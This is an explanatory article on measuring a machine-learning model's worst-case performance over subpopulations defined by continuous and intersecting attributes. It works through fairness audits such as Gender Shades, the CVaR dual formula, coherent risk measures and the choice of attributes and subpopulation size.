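# Measuring a model's worst performance over subpopulations defined by continuous and intersecting attributes

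## Why average scores and fixed groups can miss poor performance

Worst-case subpopulation performance measures how badly a machine-learning model can do on some part of the population it serves. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) develops a procedure for estimating it before a model goes into use. A common problem in testing is that a model can have a good average score and still fail a sizeable group of people, one the testers may never have thought to check.

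Testers evaluate a model on a test set, which contains cases that were not used to train it and for which they already have the right answers. For each case they compute a loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction was. The simplest loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. For a predicted quantity, such as a drug dose, the loss might be the squared distance from the right value. The average loss is the mean over the whole test set, which is the error rate when the loss is 1 or 0.

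A subgroup, or subpopulation, is any part of the population that testers can pick out by its attributes, such as age, sex or the quality of a photograph. An intersection is a subgroup that combines two or more attributes, such as women over 60 with private insurance. The overall average is the average of the subgroup averages, weighted by each subgroup's share of the test set. So a subgroup with 5% of the cases can have an error rate of 40% and add only two percentage points to the overall error rate.

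### What the average leaves out

The best-known demonstration is from 2018. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that classified a photographed face as male or female. They built a test set of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each one by sex and skin type. These are the error rates they found, in percent:

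| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test set but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. Checking one attribute at a time would have revealed a problem but not its true size. Grouping Face++'s results by skin type alone would have given a 16.5% error rate for darker-skinned people, which combines 34.5% for women with 0.7% for men.

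Some intersectional gaps are only the sum of two single-attribute gaps. Shukla (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, audited 13 open language models with 10,000 synthetic Indian personas and concluded that much of what audits report as intersectional bias can come from attributes acting independently, though a small set of real interactions remained. The gaps in *Gender Shades* are much larger than addition would predict. For Microsoft, being a woman adds 1.7 points to the error rate among lighter-skinned people, and darker skin adds 6.0 points among men, which would predict 7.7% for darker-skinned women. The measured rate was 20.8%. For IBM, the same sum gives 18.8%, against a measured 34.7%. Still, for someone deciding whether to use a program, the error rate matters more than whether its causes are additive, because people the program often gets wrong are no better off if they are.

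The companies named in the audit later updated their systems and substantially narrowed the gaps it had measured, as *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts. But Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, found similar gaps at Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's error rate was 8.66% overall and 31.37% for darker-skinned women, while Kairos's was 6.60% overall and 22.50% for darker-skinned women. Microsoft eventually stopped offering gender prediction as a general-purpose feature, as it announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*.

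An average also depends on who is in the test set. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it is used on, and a change in the mix of people is one common form. If Microsoft's four intersectional error rates stayed fixed, the program's average error would have been about 2.2% on IJB-A, an older US government face benchmark in which 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. It would have been 14.9% on the Rwandan parliamentarians, 60% of whom were darker-skinned women and the rest darker-skinned men. A tester who knew the worst error rate among large subgroups, as well as the 2.2% average, would have had a warning of the 14.9% figure.

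The same classification task still produces such gaps with attributes that few people would use to define protected groups, such as lighting and image quality. *CIFA* (Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues, 2026) crossed these features of the photograph with demographic attributes. One standard image-recognition network, tested on a public set of face photographs, was right 92.34% of the time overall, 86.59% in its worst lighting category, and 65.91% in the worst combination of demographic and photographic attributes. Part of that last drop may be chance, because the lowest of many accuracies measured on small groups tends to be below that group's true accuracy.

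### Crossing attributes empties the cells

Testing every intersection of even a few attributes can leave some groups too small to measure performance reliably. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) audited a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die, using MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The test set had 4,400 stays, of which 494 ended in death. Crossing five categories of ethnicity, two of gender and three of insurance gave 30 intersections. The largest had 817 patients and the smallest had 9, with a median of 45.5.

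Those counts make the audit look more reliable than it is, because sensitivity, the measure of most interest here, depends only on the patients who died. It is the share of them whom the model had flagged as likely to die. The number of deaths per intersection ranged from 1 to 101, with a median of 5. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) makes the general point that the effective sample size for a measure of missed cases is the number of positive cases in the smaller cell, however many people that cell contains.

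Al Noman and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 80.5% for Black patients as a whole, 94.4% for Black women on Medicare (the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people), and 40.0% for Black women in the "other" insurance category. The overall figure may hide a serious failure in the last group, but the 40.0% is very uncertain. Only five of that group's 106 patients died, and the model caught two of those deaths. Catching one more would have raised the sensitivity to 60%. A standard 95% confidence interval for two out of five (the Wilson interval, designed for small counts) runs from about 12% to 77%.

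Some of the variation is more reliable because it appears in larger groups. Among survivors whose recorded ethnicity was "other", the model wrongly predicted death for 28.2%. In the four larger intersections within that category, each with 117 to 207 patients, this false-positive rate ranged from 21.1% to 37.1%. Averaging over an ethnic category therefore hides differences that appear real, but the test set can show this only for the larger groups.

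Each added attribute multiplies the number of cells and leaves fewer people in each. Adding age in five bands to the three attributes in the hospital audit would turn 30 cells into 150, with an average of 29 patients and about three deaths in each. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives a census-style example with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation. These make 2,520 cells, so a test set of 4,400 people would have fewer than two per cell on average. Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of cells, so ten make 1,024 cells and twenty make more than a million. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) cites this growth, and the few samples left in each cell, as the reason that checking every intersection as a separate group does not work. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing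 for Fairness* (2025) also describes small samples as typical of intersectional groups.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses the term "resolution limit" for the point at which the uncertainty in a group's figure exceeds the disparity that the audit is trying to measure. Beyond that point, splitting the data into finer groups produces more figures but makes them less informative.

Auditors usually deal with small groups by setting a minimum group size. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a testing toolbox for medical imaging, lets the user set this minimum and limit how many attributes to cross. Aslam and colleagues also impose a minimum. In the hospital audit, the main comparison keeps only intersections with at least 100 patients and five deaths, which leaves ten of the thirty. This is sensible because a rate based on two or three deaths is unreliable, but the twenty excluded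 intersections contain about 740 patients, a sixth of the test set, and the main results leave them out entirely. As Roy and colleagues point out, an audit that finds no disparity can mean that none exists, that the audit examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small for the test to detect one, and the output looks the same in each case.

### Where to cut a continuous attribute

Ethnicity and insurance are recorded as categories, but someone has to divide age, income, blood pressure and image brightness into bins before a group-by-group audit can start. *Fair Enough?* (2023) raises the question of whether age should have a group for every year or three broad classes with breaks at 30 and 60, and who should choose the breaks. Buolamwini and Gebru made a similar choice in *Gender Shades*. They labelled skin on a six-point dermatological scale, then merged the six types into "lighter"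 and "darker" for their main results, partly because a label based on a photograph could easily be off by one step.

The choice of cut can change an audit's result. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models in percutaneous coronary intervention decision-making*, tested language models from 2024 and early 2025 on 93 heart patients from one hospital, asking whether each patient needed a procedure to open a narrowed artery. They compared performance in younger and older patients, repeating the comparison at a series of age cuts. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, the gap was statistically significant only when the cut was at 73, 75 or 76. An auditor who had chosen 65 in advance, a reasonable cut, would have reported no significant difference. A separate analysis that kept age continuous found that performance varied nonlinearly with age. Such a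 small sample from one hospital is weak evidence about the models themselves.

A small invented example makes the mechanism exact. Line up a population by age and give each person an age rank *z*, from 0 for the youngest to 1 for the oldest, so that *z* takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often. Suppose that the model's error rate at age rank *z* is

0.05 + 0.25(1 − |2*z* − 1|)²

The error rate is 5% at both ends of the age range and rises towards the middle, peaking at 30% for people of exactly median age. It equals 0.05 + 0.25*u*², where *u* = 1 − |2*z* − 1|. As age increases, *u* climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over the younger half of the population and falls back to 0 over the older half, so, like *z*, it takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often. The mean of *u*² is therefore 1/3, and the average error rate is 0.05 + 0.25/3, or 13.3%.

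Now split the population at the median and compare young with old. Each half contains one full slope of the hill, and each has an error rate of 13.3%. The audit finds no gap at all, and more data would only make it more certain of finding none. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms*, a review of statistical practice, puts the point generally: with two groups it is impossible to detect a relationship that isn't a straight line. Other numbers of equal bins give other answers:

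| Number of equal bins | Share of population in each | Error rate in each bin, youngest to oldest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 13.3%, 13.3% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 8.7%, 22.6%, 8.7% |
| 4 | 25% | 7.1%, 19.6%, 19.6%, 7.1% |
| 5 | 20% | 6.3%, 14.3%, 25.3%, 14.3%, 6.3% |

Going from three bins to four lowers the worst group's error rate from 22.6% to 19.6%, even though the groups are smaller and the audit seems more thorough. This happens because the middle cut falls on the peak and splits the worst-served people between two bins. Moving a cut matters as much as adding one. With two groups again, but with the cut at the youngest quarter instead of the median, the error rates are 7.1% and 15.4%, a gap of more than eight points that the median cut did not show. For this reason, *Deconfounding age effects with fair representation learning when assessing dementia* (2018) advises anyone who reports a fairness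 figure over age groups to report the number of groups as well.

Very narrow bins would show how the error rate changes across the attribute, if each bin held enough people. But if a tester divides a test set of 1,000 people into 50 bins, each bin holds only about 20, and a true error rate of 30% will routinely be measured as anything between 20% and 40%. Using narrow bins for one attribute therefore leaves too few people in each group, just as crossing several attributes does.

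Fitting a trend instead of using bins solves part of the problem. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* keeps age continuous by fitting a logistic regression, a model in which the chance of an outcome can only rise or only fall with age, and scores the model under test by how steep the fitted curves are. This avoids having to choose where to cut, but a score of zero means only that performance has no steady upward or downward trend with age. In the invented population, errors rise up to the median and fall after it, so the two trends cancel and the fitted curve would be flat.

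Real attributes pose both problems at once. Li and colleagues looked at a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and plotted its error against age alone, race alone and the two together. Performance varied significantly across combinations of age and race. Age is continuous, unlike race, and nobody could have known beforehand which ages to pair with which race. Li and colleagues therefore don't define the groups in advance. Instead, the tester chooses which attributes may define a subpopulation and how small a share of the population still matters. The goal is then to find the worst average loss in any subpopulation of at least that size.

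## How worst-case subpopulation performance is defined and calculated

Li and colleagues use Z to denote the core attributes, which are the attributes that may define a subpopulation. Z can be a single variable such as age, or a long list that mixes continuous and categorical variables. The subpopulation size, α, is the smallest share of the population that a group can make up and still be considered, so setting α to 0.2 covers every group that makes up at least a fifth of the population. The tester chooses Z and α based on what the model is for, and the same definition applies to any choice.

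### Which groups count

A subpopulation here is any part of the population that a tester could separate from the rest by looking only at Z. To state this exactly, let P be the distribution of Z in the whole population and Q its distribution in the subpopulation. Q counts if

P = *a*Q + (1 − *a*)Q′ for some *a* of at least α

where Q′ is the distribution of Z among everyone else. The population is then a mixture of two parts, and the subpopulation is the part with share *a*.

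In parallel work, *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) uses an easier-to-picture description of a subpopulation, a selection function *h*(*z*) that gives the fraction of people with attributes *z* who are included. A value of 1 means everyone with those attributes is included, 0 means no one is, and 1/3 means a random third are. The average of *h* over the population is the share *a*. Familiar groups such as women over 60 use only the values 0 and 1, but the definition also covers unusual combinations, such as men in their early forties together with women in their late seventies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this breadth may be too conservative when Z has a natural geometry, as ages and places do.

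The minimum size also limits how far a subpopulation's mix of people can differ from the population's. Any type of person can be at most 1/α times as common in the subpopulation as in the population. If α is 0.2, patients of a type that makes up 5% of the population can make up at most 25% of any subpopulation that meets the minimum size. The measure therefore also covers a model used in a new place, as long as no type of person is more than 1/α times as common there. It can't cover people who were missing from the original population. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of data from an emergency department, which can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, because some events happen only there.

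The remaining ingredient is the conditional risk, μ(Z), which is the expected loss among people with attributes Z. When the loss is 1 or 0, this is their error rate. Worst-case subpopulation performance, W_α, is the highest average of μ(Z) over all the subpopulations that count:

W_α = max over Q of the average of μ(Z) when Z has distribution Q

### Ranking people by conditional risk

Even one continuous attribute produces infinitely many subpopulations, too many to check one at a time. Checking each one is unnecessary, because the worst is always the share α of the population with the highest μ(Z).

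If a subpopulation's share of the population is larger than α, removing the members with the lowest conditional risk until the share is exactly α can't lower the average risk of those who remain. It is therefore enough to search subpopulations of exactly that size.

Suppose such a subpopulation includes some people with a conditional risk of 10% and leaves out others with a risk of 30%. Replacing a small share ε of the population from the first group with an equal share from the second keeps the subpopulation the same size and raises its average loss by ε(0.30 − 0.10)/α, so the original subpopulation was not the worst. The worst subpopulation must therefore include everyone whose risk is above some cut-off and no one whose risk is below it, because any other would allow a similar swap. People exactly at the cut-off make up the rest of the subpopulation, and it makes no difference which of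 them are included.

Here is a small case with four groups, where Z only records which group a person belongs to:

| Group | Share of population | Error rate | Share taken at α = 0.2 | Share taken at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 15% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| C | 30% | 10% | none | none |
| D | 50% | 5% | none | none |

The average error rate is 0.05 × 40 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.50 × 5 = 10.5%. For α = 0.2, groups A and B make up the required fifth of the population, and their combined error rate is (5 × 40 + 15 × 20)/20 = 25%. For α = 0.1, group A makes up only half of the required share and the other half comes from B, so the error rate is (5 × 40 + 5 × 20)/10 = 30%.

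That last calculation includes only a random third of group B. An auditor who allowed only whole groups would report 25% at α = 0.1 as well, because A and B together are the worst combination of whole groups with at least a tenth of the population. The 30% figure is the error rate in a population that is half people like those in A and half people like those in B. It is meaningful for someone worried about a change in the mix of people, but it may not be the error rate of any group that a tester could identify from Z.

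Without splitting, the calculation can give the wrong value. This happens with a common shorthand for W_α, "the average risk among people at or above the cut-off". At α = 0.1 the cut-off is 20%, and everyone in A and B is at or above it, so the shorthand gives 25% instead of 30%. Li and colleagues note that the shorthand is safe only when no block of people has a risk exactly at the cut-off. The same problem arises in finance, where *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes the corresponding measure as one that "splits the atom" of probability.

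### The dual formula

W_α can also be written as a search over a single number, η, instead of over subpopulations. E[·] denotes the average over the population, and (*x*)₊ equals *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise.

Take any subpopulation of share α, with selection function *h*. Its average loss is E[*h*(Z)μ(Z)]/α. Because *h* averages α, subtracting a number η from every μ(Z) and then adding η back at the end changes nothing:

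average loss = η + E[*h*(Z)(μ(Z) − η)]/α

Since *h* lies between 0 and 1, *h*(Z)(μ(Z) − η) is never more than (μ(Z) − η)₊. So for every subpopulation and every η,

average loss ≤ η + E[(μ(Z) − η)₊]/α

The two sides are equal when the subpopulation takes everyone whose risk is above η and nobody whose risk is below it. The worst subpopulation does exactly this when η is its cut-off. That gives the dual formula:

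W_α = min over η of { η + E[(μ(Z) − η)₊]/α }

The best η is the cut-off itself, or in other words the conditional risk of the best-served people in the worst-served group. The second term is the average distance of the group's members above that cut-off. If μ(Z) is known, a poor guess at η can only make the answer too high. For the four groups at α = 0.1, the formula gives these values:

| η | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
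|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η + E[(μ(Z) − η)₊]/α | 60% | 40% | 30% | 35% | 40% |

The lowest value is 30%, which matches the result found by ranking. It occurs at η = 20%, the error rate of the group that had to be split. At α = 0.2, the minimum isn't unique. Any η between 10% and 20% gives 25%, because the cut-off falls between groups B and C and no one has an error rate between theirs.

### The age example

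In the invented population from the previous section, the error rate is 0.05 + 0.25*u*², with *u* spread evenly between 0 at the ends of the age range and 1 at the median. The worst share α consists of the people with *u* between 1 − α and 1. The average of *u*² over that range is

(1 − (1 − α)³)/(3α) = 1 − α + α²/3

and so

W_α = 0.05 + 0.25(1 − α + α²/3) = 0.30 − 0.25α + α²/12

At α = 0.2, the worst case is 25.3%, and the worst-off group is people with age ranks from 0.4 to 0.6. The cut-off η is 21%, and the group averages 4.3 points above it. At α = 0.1, the worst case is 27.6%. At α = 1, the only subpopulation is the whole population, so the worst case equals the average, 13.3%. As α shrinks towards 0, W_α rises towards the 30% peak. No splitting is necessary here, because the people at any exact level of risk make up a negligible share of the population.

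Unlike the figures from an audit with age bins, W_α never falls when the groups get smaller:

| Share of population | Worst of the equal bins of that size | W_α |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| 33.3% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| 25% | 19.6% | 24.3% |
| 20% | 25.3% | 25.3% |

The two columns agree only when a bin happens to be centred on the peak.

Suppose instead that the errors peaked at both ends of the age range, with an error rate of 0.05 + 0.25(2*z* − 1)². The worst fifth would then be the youngest tenth and the oldest tenth. W_α would still be the same as before for every subpopulation size, because it depends only on how many people face each level of risk. Two models can therefore have identical worst-case figures even when the people they perform worst on are entirely different.

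### Averaging before ranking

The ranking uses μ(Z), the average loss of people with the same attributes, rather than each person's own loss. In the age example, the model is wrong about 13.3% of people. If a tester ranked people by their own losses, the worst 10% would all be people the model got wrong, and the "worst-case" error rate would be 100%. Ranking by μ(Z), with Z as age, gives 27.6%.

A tester gets the 100% figure by letting Z include the correct label and every input to the model. Z then determines the loss, so μ(Z) equals the loss and W_α is the average of the largest individual losses. Li and colleagues describe this as the most conservative choice of Z. It is uninformative when errors are scored 1 or 0, because W_α is then the average error rate divided by α, capped at 100%. A model whose mistakes all fall on one group gets the same figure as a model that makes as many mistakes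 at random.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, use a toy prediction problem to show the difference between ranking cases by individual loss and by expected loss. They generated a population with 15% of cases on the left of a graph and 85% on the right. Outcomes on the right had a lot of random noise, and those on the left had none. They then fitted a straight line through the origin, which cannot fit both sides well. Fitting for the lowest average error gave a line that suited the right, with an average error of 1 on the left and about 0.8 on the right. When they looked for the worst cases by individual loss, they mostly found cases on the right with large errors caused by noise, which overstated the worst-case loss. When they ranked cases by expected loss at each position, they found the group on the left, which the line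 fitted worse.

However, averaging assumes that people with the same Z have the same expected loss in every subpopulation, so it can't reveal a badly served group that Z doesn't distinguish. Duchi and colleagues give the example of using the type of crime to predict whether offenders will reoffend. Reoffending may also depend on income or location, and if the data leave these out, people of different races who committed the same type of crime may face different error rates.

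Adding attributes to Z can raise W_α but never lower it, since every group a tester could define before is still available. Suppose that in the age example half the people at every age are women, and that at each age women's error rate is 1.5 times the original curve's value and men's is half that value. The average is still 13.3%, and W_0.2 with Z as age alone is still 25.3%. With Z as age and sex, the worst fifth consists of women with age ranks from 0.3 to 0.7, and W_0.2 rises to 32%.

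### How far the worst case can exceed the average

When losses are never negative, the average alone sets a ceiling on W_α. Split the population into the worst subpopulation of share α and everyone else:

average loss = α × W_α + (1 − α) × average loss of the rest

The last term can't be below zero, so α × W_α is at most the average loss, and

W_α ≤ average loss/α

The ceiling is exact only when everyone outside the worst group has zero loss. In the age example, it is 66.7% at α = 0.2, far above the true 25.3%. It comes closer in real cases where the errors are concentrated. In *Gender Shades*, for example, Microsoft's overall error rate was 6.3%, so no group as large as the darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3% of the test set, could have had an error rate above 29.6%. The actual error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8%.

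The argument does not depend on Z, so the ceiling applies to groups defined by any attributes, including unrecorded ones. If a model's average error rate is 1%, its error rate is at most 5% on any group that makes up 20% of the population. The ceiling rises to 20% for a group of 5%, and to 100% for a group of 1%, so it no longer limits the error. Measuring W_α for a chosen Z gives a much tighter figure but covers only the groups that Z can define.

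### From finance to model testing

In finance, the average of the worst α share of a distribution is called conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, so W_α is the CVaR of μ(Z). Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved the dual formula while looking for investment portfolios with a low risk of large losses. Investors commonly used value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio has, say, a 95% chance of not exceeding. Value-at-risk corresponds to η and marks where the worst 5% of outcomes begin, but it doesn't measure how bad they get. CVaR does, by averaging over them. The original proof assumed that losses vary smoothly, with no block of probability at a single value. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to cases like the four groups above, where the cut-off can fall inside a block.

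Machine-learning researchers used the idea to train models. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) addresses services such as speech recognition, where users who get poor results leave. The data then contain fewer people like them, and the next version of the model may serve that group even worse. The researchers assumed they knew a minimum share for the smallest group but not who was in it. They trained models to do well on the worst reweighting of the data within a fixed distance of the original, which guarantees an upper limit on every group's average loss. In a simulation based on survey answers from people who had tried a text-autocomplete system, this raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using it from 0.70 to 0.85. Because the method reweights individual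 losses, its worst case can consist entirely of errors, which makes the upper limit loose, as described above.

Duchi and colleagues replaced individual losses with μ(Z) and trained models to minimise W_α, which is harder. Their guarantee weakens quickly as the number of attributes grows. Li and colleagues also point out that each training step involves an optimisation problem whose number of variables is the square of the number of examples, so 10,000 examples give 100 million variables.

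Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, applied the same definition to medical and social experiments, replacing the loss with the effect of a treatment, to find out whether a treatment that works on average still works for every large enough part of the population. Suppose a negative effect is desirable and effects follow a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. The average effect over the worst 90% of people is then positive, so the treatment harms that group on average. (Jeong and Namkoong give this average as 0.184, but their formula yields about 0.095, which is also positive.) The ceiling of average loss/α does not apply here, because effects can be negative.

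Testing a finished model is a narrower task than training one because the model stays fixed and only W_α has to be found. Subbaswamy and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2020, and Li and colleagues presented theirs at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Li and colleagues later published a longer paper in the journal *Mathematics of Operations Research*.

The method from Subbaswamy and colleagues also lets the tester hold some attributes fixed. For example, a hospital might ask how a diagnostic model would perform if doctors ordered tests differently for the same patients. The subpopulation must then have the same mix of patients as the whole population, so the tester ranks each type of patient separately and uses a separate cut-off η for each. In the example with age and sex, holding the age mix fixed means taking the worst fifth of people at every age. All of them are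 women, and the worst case drops from 32% to 20%. Subbaswamy and colleagues tried both versions on a real diagnostic model, looking for the worst 60% of patients. The worst group's age distribution was very different from that of the full data when any change in the mix was allowed, but the same when only the ordering of tests could change.

### Combining several sizes

Because a tester may care about groups of more than one size, Li and colleagues also consider weighted averages of W_α over different values of α. For the four groups, weighting α = 0.1 and α = 1 equally gives (30 + 10.5)/2, or 20.25%. This is the same as an average over everyone in which each person in the worst tenth has a weight of 5.5 and everyone else has a weight of 0.5. If people disagree about the weights, the tester can calculate the result for each proposed set and report the highest, which Li and colleagues call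 the generalised worst-case subpopulation performance.

This generalised measure turns out to be equivalent to a class of measures that financial mathematicians had already defined by other means. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, explains what they wanted to improve on. An average is suitable when good and bad outcomes can safely cancel out, which is rarely true of safety. Planning for the worst possible outcome means giving full attention to events that may be extremely unlikely. A limit on how often losses exceed some level ignores how large they are when they do. A measure of risk is coherent if it meets four conditions, which for model testing amount to the following:

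1. **Convexity.** If each case goes at random to one of two models, the risk of the combination is no higher than the corresponding average of their separate risks.
2. **Monotonicity.** If one model's expected loss is at least as high as another's for every kind of person, its risk is at least as high too.
3. **Translation equivariance.** Adding a fixed amount to everyone's loss adds the same amount to the risk.
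4. **Positive homogeneity.** Multiplying every loss by ten multiplies the risk by ten.

Some common measures break these conditions. Suppose that one model is wrong about half of the youngest 15% of people, another is wrong about half of the oldest 15%, and both are otherwise perfect. For each model, W_0.2 is 37.5%. If a coin toss decides which model handles each case, the error rate is 25% in both age groups and W_0.2 falls to 25%, which is consistent with convexity. The cut-off η, used alone, violates convexity. Each model puts only 15% of people at risk of error, so its cut-off for the worst fifth is 0%, the same as for a flawless model. The combination puts 30% of people at risk, so its cut-off is 25%.

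Rockafellar also rejects the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation, because it is not coherent. If a model is wrong half the time for everyone, its average error rate is 50%, with no variation between people. If the model then becomes perfect for a tenth of the population and stays the same for the rest, the average falls to 45%, but the standard deviation rises to 15 percentage points. The average plus two standard deviations therefore rises from 50% to 75%, so the model's score gets worse even though it has improved for some people and got worse for nobody.

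Li and colleagues show that every generalised worst-case subpopulation performance is coherent. Conversely, under mild technical conditions, any coherent measure that depends only on how many people face each level of risk equals the highest of some set of weighted averages of W_α. This result is called the Kusuoka representation, after Shigeo Kusuoka, who published it in 2001. Choosing such a measure therefore amounts to choosing how much weight to give groups of each size. For instance, Hashimoto and colleagues use a variant of the dual formula that squares the distances above η, which gives some weight to arbitrarily small groups.

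All of these conditions can be questioned, but positive homogeneity is the easiest to doubt, because a dosing error ten times as large may be far more than ten times as harmful. A tester can partly account for this by including the extra harm in the loss. *Optimization of Convex Risk Functions* credits Föllmer and Schied with axioms for convex risk functions, a broader class that need not satisfy positive homogeneity.

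A more serious objection is that the measure does not take into account who the worst-off people are. Li and colleagues, like Hashimoto and colleagues, base their approach on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a just arrangement makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Hashimoto and colleagues list standard criticisms of that principle, including that it is extremely averse to risk and that it concerns an abstract worst-off group instead of actual demographic groups or individuals. The first criticism applies less to W_α, since α can be anything from 1, which gives the plain average, down to nearly 0. The second applies fully, because a worst group of blurry photographs counts exactly as much as a worst group of people with a long history of discrimination, if the two have the same size and error rate. Hashimoto and colleagues considered their own method unsuitable for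 decisions about loans, crime or admissions, partly because the groups it protects may not be the ones known to have suffered from bias.

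## Choosing the attributes, the loss and the smallest subpopulation

The worst-case figure depends heavily on three choices that Li and colleagues leave to the tester: which attributes to include in Z, how to score a bad prediction, and the minimum subpopulation size, α. For the same model and test set, W_α can be close to the average loss or several times as high. A developer who wanted a flattering figure could include few attributes and set α high. Comparing two models therefore requires the same choices for both, preferably made before the tester sees any results.

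### Narrow and wide sets of attributes

Adding an attribute to Z can raise W_α but never lower it, as the example with age and sex illustrated. The dual formula shows why, and also when the addition makes no difference. Suppose a tester adds an attribute A. The old risk μ(Z) of people with attributes Z is the average of their new, finer risks μ(Z, A). The function (*x* − η)₊ is flat below η and rises in a straight line above it, so averaging the risks first never gives more than averaging afterwards:

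(μ(Z) − η)₊ ≤ E[(μ(Z, A) − η)₊ | Z]

The bar means "among people with attributes Z". Adding A therefore never lowers the value of the dual formula at any η, so it never lowers the minimum either. The two sides are equal if everyone with the same Z stays on the same side of η. An attribute that only separates members of the worst group from one another doesn't change W_α.

In the earlier example with groups A to D, W_0.2 was 25%. If a new attribute splits group A (5% of people, with a 40% error rate) into halves with error rates of 60% and 20%, the worst fifth is still A and B, and W_0.2 is still 25%. But the attribute might instead split group D, which is half the population and has the lowest error rate, 5%. If one part, 5% of the population, has an error rate of 50% and the other 45% has no errors, the worst fifth becomes the new 5% group, all of A and two-thirds of B. W_0.2 then rises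 to 32.5%, because the narrower Z had averaged the new group's errors with those of the rest of D.

The main argument for a wide Z is that a narrow one can't separate out subgroups by the attributes it omits. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) present a testing procedure called AFISP and try it on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. They let 91 features define a subgroup, including over 80 illnesses, age, sex, hospital size and season of admission. The features don't have to be inputs to the model. In their example, if Z holds only age, race and sex, a subset of Black men under 30 has the same mix of illnesses as Black men under 30 in the whole data. If Z also includes illnesses, the subset could consist only of those who have sickle cell disease or type 1 diabetes.

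A narrow Z makes the worst group easier to describe, reduces the data needed for the estimate, and gives a less pessimistic figure. For warfarin dosing, Li and colleagues put every model input into Z. They called this extra conservative but argued that a dosing model should work for all patients, whatever their genes or existing conditions. They tried several choices of Z for models that classify land use in satellite images. Using only region and year gave a milder worst case than adding longitude, latitude and cloud cover.

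Adding the correct answer, here the type of land use, to the attributes raised the worst-case loss sharply for every model. Some types of land use are harder to recognise than others, so part of a high loss may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than a fixable defect. Including the answer makes sense when its frequency may change, for example if a disease becomes more common. If Z contains only whether a patient has the disease, μ(Z) takes two values, the share of sick patients the model misses and the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags. Adding a few broad attributes to Z gives those two rates for each group. If Z also contains every input, it determines each individual loss, and the worst case under 0–1 loss becomes the uninformative one described earlier.

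Z can also contain an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or image so that similar items get similar lists. Li and colleagues put the name of each land-use type into 17 stock phrases, such as "satellite photo of a CLASSNAME", and passed them through the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. Using these embeddings in place of the land-use types, or alongside them, made no significant difference, and the models kept the same order. This is expected from the definition, because each type has its own fixed embedding, so the embeddings can't define any subpopulation that the types could not. The experiment shows that the procedure can take embeddings as input, but not whether embeddings of individual images or documents would reveal groups that the recorded attributes miss. Such groups would also be hard to name, because the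 individual numbers in an embedding have no obvious meaning.

### Worst groups that nobody would recognise

The worst subpopulation is whatever collection of people has the highest risk. A common objection to the measure is that these people may be scattered across the attributes and match no community, ward or type of patient. A wide Z makes this objection more serious. The AFISP paper acknowledges that its worst subset will probably be a mixture of several subgroups. For example, if Black girls under 18 make up 8% of the data, they could make up 60% of the worst tenth, with other people making up the remaining 40%.

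This objection has most force when someone wants to reject a model because of a high W_α, since the figure may belong to a mixture that will never turn up as a hospital's patients or a product's users. A low W_α is stronger evidence, because W_α covers every recognisable group of share α or more, and a low value is reassuring about all of them.

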